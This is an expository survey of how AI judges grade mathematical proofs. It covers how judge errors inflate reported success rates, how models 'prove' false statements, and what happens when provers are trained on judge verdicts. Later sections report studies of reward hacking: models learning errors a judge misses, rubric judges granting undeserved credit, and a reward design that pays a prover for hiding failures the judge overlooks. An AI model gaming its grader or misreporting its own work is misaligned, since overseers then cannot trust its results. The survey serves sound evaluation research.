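Every proof of a false statement is invalid, but models often write one when asked. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 504 competition problems to make them false but plausible, and GPT-5 "proved" 29% of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a similar test based on recent research papers, in which GPT-5.5 avoided this error 72% of the time and the next-best model only 38%. Judges are therefore likely to be given such proofs, especially when someone tries to prove many open conjectures.

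There is little direct evidence on how judges respond. Gonzalez and colleagues discuss two cases in detail. In one, experts recognised that an algebra problem contained a false statement and gave the proofs low marks. One proof claimed that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, although they are a standard example of a ring that is not one. Nearly every leading judge gave such proofs a passing score of 0.9.

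The other case concerns minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. The problem asks for a proof that a network has only one such tree if and only if two conditions hold, but one direction of that statement is false. One solution gave a valid counterexample, and DeepSeek-V3 gave it 0.75, deducting marks because it had refuted the statement instead of proving it. The team presents this as a judge punishing a correct insight, but the judge also accepted the solution's claim that the second condition alone is equivalent to having only one tree, which seems to be a second mistake. An expert who marked GPT-5 Pro's answer to the same problem called that claim false and gave the answer 0.25.

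Petrov and colleagues provide broader evidence from best-of-n selection. They had two Qwen models write four responses to each false statement and choose one by a knockout tournament, with each model judging its own responses. For the smaller model, this reduced the share of responses that went along with the falsehood from 55.6% to 50.2%. A perfect selector would have reduced it to roughly 43%, so the judge achieved less than half of the possible improvement, often keeping a false proof when a more truthful response was available. The experiment covers only two models, each judging its own work, so we can't tell from it how often an independent judge would do the same.

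Judges do much better when they are told that the statement is false. In the same study, a judge based on GPT-5-mini received both the original problem and the altered one, and only had to classify how each response dealt with the falsehood. It agreed with human labels 95% of the time, but the information it was given isn't available for an open problem. Telling a model to check the statement before proving it cut one model's rate of false proofs by 34 percentage points, but the study tested this on models writing proofs, not on judges.

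### Favouring proofs by the same model

A judge that gives its own proofs high marks may be biased, or the proofs may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore recommends comparing a judge's marks with an independent measure of quality. *Beyond Benchmarks* makes this possible for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where people reviewed all the grades:

| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
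|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

With only six problems, the results are much better evidence that Gemini and Claude were lenient judges than that they favoured their own proofs. Both overrated their own proofs by more than 11 percentage points, but Gemini overrated Claude's by even more, 19 points. Weaker proofs leave more room for overrating, so it is fairer to measure the overrating as a share of the points the proofs had lost. For Gemini, that share was 44% on its own proofs and 36% on Claude's. For Claude, it was 22% on its own and 23% on Gemini's. The jury that combined all three judges came within one percentage point of each model's reviewed score, so in this case the leniency of two judges did not carry over to the group.

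In the university-level study, Gonzalez and colleagues estimated how much a judge's mark rises when a model from the same family wrote the proof, after adjusting for the experts' mark and the judge's general strictness. The effect was close to zero or slightly negative for the Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families, and +0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale for Gemini. The team calls these effects negligible, and they are small compared with the judges' general leniency. Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge that had also written some of the proofs, so the study provides little evidence of how the other judges would mark their own work.

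*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence from outside mathematics that judges favour models from their own family, even when using a marking scheme. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that the judges preferred something about the answers themselves. If proof judges have a similar preference, it would be hard to distinguish from a shared blind spot, because a model that misses a gap while writing a proof may miss it again while judging.

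## How judge errors inflate a reported success rate

When a judge grades a benchmark, the published score is usually the share of proofs it passes. That share includes invalid proofs the judge accepted and excludes valid ones it rejected. On hard problems, the score can be far above the true success rate, even if the judge agrees with experts on most proofs.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

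Suppose a system writes one proof for each of 1,000 problems and 100 of the proofs are valid. A judge with a recall of 95% and a false accept rate of 10% passes 95 of the 100 valid proofs and 90 of the 900 invalid ones. It passes 185 proofs in total, so the system's reported rate is 18.5% when its true rate is 10%. In general,

reported rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false accept rate

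For a system that never succeeds, the reported rate equals the false accept rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals

false accept rate / (false accept rate + false reject rate)

For the judge in the example, this is 10/(10 + 5), or about 67%. Below that level, the invalid proofs it passes outnumber the valid ones it rejects.

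GPT-5.2 Pro had a false accept rate of 34.4% and a false reject rate of 11.0% on the university problems in QEDBENCH. Experts passed 67.7% of those proofs, and the formula gives a reported rate of 71%, close to the experts' rate. If the judge kept the same error rates on problems where only 5% of proofs were valid, the reported rate would be 37%.

### When valid proofs are rare

The table uses the judge from the first example, with a recall of 95% and a false accept rate of 10%:

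| True rate | Reported rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 90% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 51% |
| 2% | 11.7% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1% |

At a true rate of 2%, 20 of every 1,000 candidates are valid. The judge accepts 19 of them, along with 98 of the 980 invalid ones, so only 19 of the 117 accepted proofs are valid. The reported rate hardly changes between the last two rows, although one system is 20 times as successful as the other.

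A pass from the judge multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by the judge's recall divided by its false accept rate, a factor of 9.5 here. If 2% of proofs are valid, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 9.5 to 49, a probability of about 16%. For nine in ten accepted proofs to be valid, the odds would have to rise by a factor of 441. That requires a false accept rate of about 0.2%, far below that of any judge in QEDBENCH.

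### Many attempts at one problem

Writing more candidates gives the judge more chances to accept an invalid proof. GPT-5 accepted 7 of the 48 invalid olympiad proofs that Mahdavi and colleagues gave it, or 14.6%. Suppose a system writes 24 candidates for a problem it cannot solve, and the judge accepts each with that probability, independently of the others. The chance that the judge rejects all 24 is (41/48)²⁴, or about 2%, so it accepts at least one invalid proof about 98% of the time. A sample of 48 gives only a rough estimate of the false accept rate, but even at a rate of 7%, the judge would accept an invalid proof for more than 80% of such problems.

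Independence is a strong assumption. The next table shows how the chance that the judge accepts at least one of the 24 invalid candidates depends on how its errors are distributed, with the average false accept rate held at 14.6%.

| Pattern of errors | One verdict per proof | Majority of nine verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Every verdict is an independent draw | 98% | 11% |
| The judge always passes the same 14.6% of invalid proofs, scattered at random across problems | 98% | 98% |
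| The judge always passes every invalid proof on 14.6% of problems, and none on the rest | 15% | 15% |

If the candidates for a problem share a flaw that the judge cannot detect, the judge's errors are concentrated on fewer problems, which lowers the chance of a false accept on any one problem, as in the bottom row. But on the affected problems, taking more votes does not remove the false accepts, because the judge repeats the same error each time.

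Real judges share many errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems with known answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The share of right answers accepted rose by a smaller factor, so a slightly smaller proportion of the accepted answers were right. On GPQA, the set of science questions, the same procedure cut false accepts by a quarter. Both sets test final answers rather than proofs, but the results show that the value of extra votes has to be tested for each kind of problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, cites a finding that the votes of nine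 frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes.

Iyengar also gives an exact formula for a system that writes n candidates and submits a random one from those the judge accepts. If the judge passes any given candidate with probability s, the chance of submitting a valid proof is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

As n grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the success rate approaches the judge's precision. The table shows the formula's results when 2% of candidates are valid, all problems are equally hard, and the judge again has a recall of 95% and a false accept rate of 10%.

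| Candidates per problem | At least one is valid | Judge accepts at least one | Submitted proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 99.8% | 16% |

If a benchmark counted a problem as solved whenever the judge accepted any of 50 candidate proofs, it would report a success rate of nearly 100%, but the user would receive a valid proof for only 16% of the problems.

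Submitting the highest-scoring candidate can do better than this, but only if the judge can tell apart candidates for the same problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four its top score, the expected quality of the choice is about 0.74, even if the judge's scores track quality well across problems.

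*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proving research-level theorems in theoretical computer science, reports one figure based on a single run per problem and another that counts a problem if the judge accepts any run. The paper calls its measure "verifier acceptance", which is more accurate than "success rate", and uses a second judge to check how much the results depend on the first. One of its authors also reviewed ten accepted proofs from one system and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but even if the judge's precision were only 74%, ten accepted proofs would all be correct about 5% of the time.

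The ceiling on repeated attempts was already known from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write many programs for each task. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's standard tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check which of those worked. They argued that trying again cannot lower the probability that an accepted program is wrong. Because of this ceiling, some weaker models would not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate even with unlimited attempts.

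Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for submitting a wrong program. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on a hard task. The limit does not apply to proof checkers.

### Why the top score is too high

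Even a judge that is neither lenient nor harsh on average will overrate the candidate it scores highest, because a top score usually reflects both the candidate's quality and an error in its favour.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect when quality and errors both follow a normal distribution:

average overrating = (1 − h) × σ × κ

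Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and h is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences in quality. The factor κ depends on the number of candidates and is about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.

Suppose 16 candidates deserve 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and h is 0.5. The winner's score will be about 3 + 1.41 × 1.77, or 5.5, but half of its lead over the average is error, so it deserves about 4.25. If all 16 candidates were equally good, the whole lead would be error.

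Scoring the winner again with the same judge corrects only the random part of this error.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These errors came from the small number of questions rather than from a judge, but selection inflates the winner's score in the same way.

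### False progress between systems

A benchmark can be wrong about the size of two success rates and still rank the systems correctly, provided the judge treats both systems alike. It often doesn't. Suppose that two systems are each right 10% of the time and that the judge has a recall of 95% on both. The second system writes more persuasive wrong proofs, which doubles the false accept rate from 10% to 20%:

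- First system: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18.5%
- Second system: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 27.5%

The second system appears 9 points better but solves no more problems than the first. With 200 problems, the difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance, and a larger benchmark would only make the false result look more certain.

The same mechanism can hide real progress. A third system might be right 15% of the time but make errors that are easier to spot, so the judge passes only 5% of its wrong proofs. Its reported rate would be 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 18.5%, the same as the first system's.

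There is good evidence that stronger models write wrong answers that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that judges rejected far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound.

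Iyengar found a similar pattern in programs. The false accept rate, the share of wrong programs that passed a benchmark's standard tests, ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and found that it was lower for weaker models. Both findings can hold because precision also depends on how often the model is correct. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. If a weak model is correct 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 88% of its accepted programs are correct. If a strong model is correct 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, about 97% of its accepted programs are correct.

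For judges that give scores, the choice of pass mark may be part of the problem. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 scoring models. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from the stronger model than from the weaker one. When Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more wrong answers from the stronger model, which is what chance would produce. A judge that returns only pass or fail can't be adjusted this way.

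*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of proof quality, avoided judges by building its benchmark from problems with final answers. It had tried three cheaper judges and found them either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models.

A judge that agrees closely with experts can still make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems graded by biased judges. A sound test should find a difference in 5% of such comparisons. With pass-or-fail verdicts and a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, usually considered excellent agreement, tests on the raw verdicts found a difference in about 37%. For scores on a rating scale, false differences were most likely when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90. When a judge makes few random errors, its consistent bias is easier to detect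 and can appear in the test as a real difference between the systems.

Selecting among systems also inflates scores, because people pay most attention to whichever system ranks first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the results of 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. They estimate that luck in the choice of tasks inflated the top score of 79.2% by about 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Inflation from luck would remain even with a perfect judge. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so for the same systems it would be about four times as large on a benchmark of 30 problems.

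### Correcting a reported rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the reported rate can be solved for the true one:

true rate = (reported rate − false accept rate) / (recall − false accept rate)

For a reported rate of 20%, a recall of 95% and a false accept rate of 13%, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.82, or about 8.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges.

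The corrected figure should be reported with its own margin of error, which can be wide. Suppose the 20% comes from 1,000 problems, and experts graded 100 valid and 100 invalid proofs to measure the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval, which includes the uncertainty from both sets of proofs, then runs from 0 to about 15%. Nearly all of this width comes from uncertainty in the false accept rate. With 100 invalid proofs, the margin of error on that rate is almost 7 percentage points either way, and each point moves the corrected rate by about 1.1 points. Grading more invalid proofs and fewer valid ones therefore narrows the interval. With about 173 invalid and 27 valid, it runs from roughly 1.5% to 15%.

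When valid proofs are this rare, experts can learn more by ignoring the judge and grading a random sample of 200 of the system's own proofs. If they found 17 valid, the estimate would be 8.5%, plus or minus about 4 points. Lee and colleagues show that the correction beats expert grading alone only when the judge is accurate enough and the true rate is not too close to 0 or 100%.

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts with expert grades. In its simplest form, experts grade a random sample of the system's proofs, and the method adjusts the reported rate by the difference between the experts' pass rate and the judge's on that sample. If the judge passes 20% of all 1,000 proofs, and in a sample of 200 it passes 40 while the experts pass 17, the adjustment is −11.5 points and the estimate is again 8.5%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less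 informative. By Arawjo's formula, the estimate would then be about as precise as one from 270 expert grades alone, and the margin of error would fall to a little over 3 points. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert grades for each system, from a random sample that nobody used to tune the judge.

The correction fails when the error rates don't apply to the proofs being judged. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of valid proofs changes, as long as the judge's error rates on valid and invalid proofs stay the same. That condition is hard to meet when the error rates come from another model's proofs. Suppose someone measures a false accept rate of 10% on the first of the two equal systems above and uses it to correct both. The corrected success rate is 10% for the first system, which is right, but (0.275 − 0.10)/0.85, or 20.6%, for the second. The correction widens the false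 gap between them from 9 points to almost 11.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that such an error grows as the difference between recall and the false accept rate shrinks. Fiedler demonstrates this on biology questions with known answers, where the model Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5:

| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
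|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse and still gave an interval that looked conclusive. Separate error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right, but its interval did not contain the true value. The judge was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and no method fully corrected for that. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates are poor or differ between models.

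Testing a judge on planted errors can mislead in the same way. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a judge's false accept rate should be measured on the mistakes of the model it will judge, because a judge may catch random errors well but miss the ones that model tends to make.

Repeated attempts cause another mismatch. A false accept rate of 14.6% for single candidates can become 98% for a problem with 24 candidates, so the first figure can't be used to correct a score that counts the best of 24. The error rates must be measured on the system's final submissions. A system that revises its proofs after reading the judge's comments can also learn what the judge overlooks. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) gives a stopping rule for this case, designed to keep the expected share of wrong answers among the accepted ones below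 a chosen level.

### What false accepts cost expert reviewers

When experts check every accepted proof, false accepts cost them time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give the average number of reviews needed for each valid proof found:

reviews = 1 + (1 − base rate) × false accept rate / (base rate × recall)

The average number of accepted proofs that experts must review to find a correct one is one divided by the judge's precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct. If 2% of all proofs are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 10% of the incorrect ones, experts need 1 + 0.098/0.019, or about 6, reviews on average. Without a judge, they would need 50.

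Nie and colleagues tested several judges based on GPT-OSS-120B, each set to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs. The baseline takes 16 verdicts on each whole proof and counts the votes to reject. Their method, OSVerify, splits a proof into parts and has the model look for possible errors in each. The model then checks each suspected error separately, and the system rejects the proof if the checks confirm a serious one. The team also trained a version of the model to do these checks. The table applies the formula to their results at an assumed base rate of 2%. Putnam100 contains competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

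| Method | Invalid proofs rejected, Putnam100 | Reviews per valid proof | Invalid proofs rejected, FirstProof-Eval | Reviews per valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4% | 33 | 35.9% | 34 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 16 | 58.0% | 23 |
| OSVerify, trained | 89.6% | 6 | 62.3% | 20 |

The team chose each method's threshold on the same proofs it used for the test, so these figures are all probably somewhat optimistic. The number of reviews also depends heavily on the share of proofs that are valid. If only one research proof in 1,000 were valid, experts using the trained version would need about 400 reviews to find each valid proof.

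## Training a prover on a judge's verdicts

Training a prover (the model that writes the proofs) on a judge's verdicts changes the proofs it writes. A false accept rate measured before training therefore no longer holds, even if the judge does not change.

### From verdict to reward

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the prover writes a group of proofs, often 16, for one problem, and the judge scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from every score, then adjusts the prover to make proofs above the average more likely and proofs below it less likely. If four proofs score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.625, and the program reinforces the first two equally, even if the second is invalid and the judge missed the error. When every proof in a group gets the same score, the prover learns nothing from that problem, so teams choose problems that it solves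 only some of the time.

Best-of-n doesn't change the prover, so a judge's mistake on one problem doesn't affect the next, but in training the mistakes accumulate. Suppose that out of 100 proofs, 20 are valid, 72 have errors that the judge always catches, and 8 rely on a kind of invented lemma that the judge always accepts. The table shows two ways training could remove all the rejected proofs.

| | Before training | Accepted proofs keep the same mix | Invented lemmas are easier to learn |
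|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 20 | 71 | 10 |
| Invalid, judge passes | 8 | 29 | 90 |
| Invalid, judge rejects | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's pass rate | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| False accept rate | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The prover is much better than before in the middle column and half as good in the right column, but the reward is the same in both.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this problem. They studied general instructions rather than proofs, and used a large reward model, a network that scores responses, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As the small model's score rose, the large model's score, which stood for the truth, rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

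true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the original model's usual output, α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). The team found the formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Best-of-n moves slowly along this curve, because d² is only about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning can go much further, since each step starts from the model the last step produced. It also has to move further for the same gain, so distance alone doesn't show which method is riskier. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score that optimisation could reach.

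Ordinary random errors can't explain the fall in the true score. If the small model's score were the true score plus normally distributed noise, optimising it would push it above the true score, as picking the top candidate does, but the true score would keep rising. A fall requires another kind of error, such as systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit during training.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its judge and its prover

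One response to this problem is to keep improving the judge as the prover improves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. Experts first scored AI-written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The company then trained a judge to predict those scores without a reference solution. The judge's reward was one minus the distance between its score and the expert's.

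Under this reward, a judge that gives a flawed proof the same score as the expert, say 0.5, earns full reward even if the error it describes does not exist. The team therefore had experts rate the judge's criticisms, and trained a second model to check whether the errors in a criticism are real and justify the score. It then multiplied the judge's score reward by the second model's rating. On proofs held back from training, the second model's average rating of the judge's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. This rise is weaker evidence than expert ratings would be, because the second model had also supplied part of the judge's reward.

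The prover had a related fault. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the judge could easily find errors. Shao and colleagues made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × judge's score + 0.24 × agreement × quality of the self-assessment

Agreement is one minus the absolute difference between the prover's score for its own proof and the judge's score. The second model rates the self-assessment, and the table covers the case where it gives full marks.

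| Judge's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover scores higher for admitting a failure than for hiding it if the judge has detected the failure. If the judge has missed it, as in the second row, admitting it scores 0.24 points lower than staying silent. The formula rewards agreement with the judge, so it rewards honesty only when the judge is right.

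As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, so the judge needed new training examples. The team automated the labelling. The judge analyses each new proof many times, and the second model checks every analysis that reports an error. If the second model confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported errors, the proof gets a 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling.

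But if the judge never finds a proof's error, the program labels the proof as correct, and the next judge learns to pass it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts but give no figures.

The strength of the results depends on who did the grading:

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems | DeepSeek's own judge | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas |
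| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO | DeepSeek's own judge | Scores rose as the prover revised its proofs |
| 2025 IMO | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the easier half, competitive on the harder half |

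In the first test, only DeepSeek's prover had trained on the verdicts of this line of judges, so its lead could come from better proofs, proofs that suit the judge, or both. The expert grades are much stronger evidence that the system proves hard theorems. Its 118 points on the Putnam beat the best human score of 90. But the grades don't show how much of the success came from the training, because the system also searched extensively in the three competitions. It started with 64 proofs per problem, judged each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

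### Training with one judge and testing with another

Moshkov and colleagues used most of DeepSeek's reward design to train one version of Nemotron, but gave the self-assessment no weight, so the reward was just the judge's score for the proof. Each training step used 2,048 proofs, 16 for each of 128 problems. To track progress, the team plotted the reward next to GPT-5.5's scores on 133 competition problems, and both rose quickly.

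A second judge from another company makes it less likely that the rise comes from one model's peculiarities. But both judges can still make the same error, as Nemotron's judges and GPT-5.5 did at the 2026 IMO.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) went further and had a person read some of the proofs. They first trained a small model on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then rewarded it with marks from GPT-OSS-20B, a cheap judge with a marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro graded the tests. As the reward rose in the second stage, the model's score rose from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench, both of which are sets of olympiad problems.

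An experienced evaluator on the team found no clear sign of reward hacking in a sample of the proofs. The evaluator's marks agreed with Gemini's on most problems, though Gemini's were occasionally a little high. Their marks differed greatly on one proof, a long calculation for a 2025 IMO problem, which the evaluator rejected for an algebraic error and too many gaps. This is encouraging, since it shows that training on a cheap judge's marks does not always produce obvious exploits. But the evidence is one person's reading of a sample, and Gemini was not fully independent, because it had also written the marking schemes used in training.

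### When the reward and the quality part ways

The most detailed measurements of such divergence cover medicine and science, not proofs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Qwen model to answer open questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. During training, a single judge, either the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of three frontier models then applied the same criteria to the same answers, but its verdicts did not affect training.

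With the weak judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two stayed close together. The team also looked at the criteria for which an answer had just begun to earn credit, and measured how much of this new credit all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
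| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit in medicine was probably undeserved. The judge tended to accept answers that met only part of a requirement, left it unstated, or merely addressed the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

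On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving. These results support the panel's verdict that the weak judge's later rewards did not reflect better answers.

When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare answers without the criteria, the judges preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so a judge could apply them correctly and still reward a worse answer. A marking scheme for proofs could have the same fault if it rewards milestones but does not penalize a common error.

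Even a judge that has the correct answers can give high scores to wrong work. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on school mathematics, using a slightly larger model with access to the correct answers as the judge. The judge's scores rose while the trained model's real accuracy collapsed.

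*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar late collapse when a model judges its own reasoning. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Including them is easy for problems with final answers but harder for proofs.

### Why the training record is not enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that a team is not guaranteed to notice the problem by studying the reward more closely. The paper divides responses into correct ones, wrong ones that the judge accepts, and rejected ones. The reward depends only on the total share accepted. If a judge accepts 50% of responses and a fifth of those are wrong, 40% of all responses are correct. If it later accepts 60% and two-fifths of those are wrong, only 36% are correct. The reward has risen by 10 percentage points while correctness has fallen by 4.

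Two effects determine whether errors become a larger share of accepted responses. First, accepted errors earn reward, so training reinforces them, and does so more strongly as they become more common. Second, as the model learns, a change that makes correct responses more likely can also affect accepted errors. If a prover adopts a confident, complete-looking style, for example, accepted errors may increase even more than correct responses. Other changes can limit accepted errors.

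A training run produces a record of problems, responses, verdicts and model updates. This record would be exactly the same whether every response the judge accepted was correct or some were wrong, so a program that sees only the record, with no other information about correctness, can't tell the two cases apart. More verdicts from the same judge don't add the missing information, but an expert who reads the proofs does.

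Moya and colleagues propose using such audits during training. Auditors check whether some accepted responses are correct, and the training program updates the model to make the errors they find less likely. It removes the part of the update that would change the overall acceptance rate, so that probability moves from accepted errors to correct responses.

The team tested the method on a small language model that replaced digits according to rules, with an automatic judge that inspected only part of each answer. After ordinary training, the judge accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a quarter of them.

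The task was designed to make one kind of error easy, and a program could perform the audits with almost no effort. The theory also assumes a judge that never changes and never rejects a correct response, and its main guarantee requires the audits to cover all the accepted errors. Proofs take far more work to audit. In a step of 2,048 proofs with half accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would take 256 expert readings, and the next step would need more. The result is a strong reason to get some information from outside the judge, but it doesn't yet offer a practical way to control training on ordinary-language proofs.

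### A judge that imitates Lean

Formal proofs avoid much of this trouble because Lean can supply the reward, but Lean can be slow. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained a prover on 1,024 proofs per step, and checking them took about 420 of the step's 1,050 seconds. They trained a judge to predict Lean's verdicts and used its predictions in place of checks that had not finished.

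The judge consists of two language models trained on 4.84 million programs that Lean had labelled. The first model gives a quick yes or no on whether a proof is valid. If the answer is yes, the second model predicts the goals and error messages that Lean would produce at each line. The judge accepts a proof only if neither model finds it invalid. On 68,932 programs from other provers, its verdict matched Lean's 87.8% of the time.

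During training, Lean and the judge work on the same proofs at once. The judge finishes after about 90 seconds, when Lean has returned verdicts for about 43% of the proofs. The training program uses all of these and takes the judge's predictions for most of the rest. This cuts the time per step to 720 seconds, or by about 31%. The table shows how many of 488 competition problems the prover then solved on its first attempt, with Lean checking every proof:

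| Source of rewards | Problems solved | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.8% | – |
| Lean, up to 60 seconds per proof | 62.4% | 1,050 |
| Lean and the two-model judge | 62.2% | 720 |
| Lean, up to 13 seconds per proof | 59.8% | 720 |
| The two-model judge without Lean | 59.0% | not reported |
| Lean and a much smaller judge | 48.4% | not reported |

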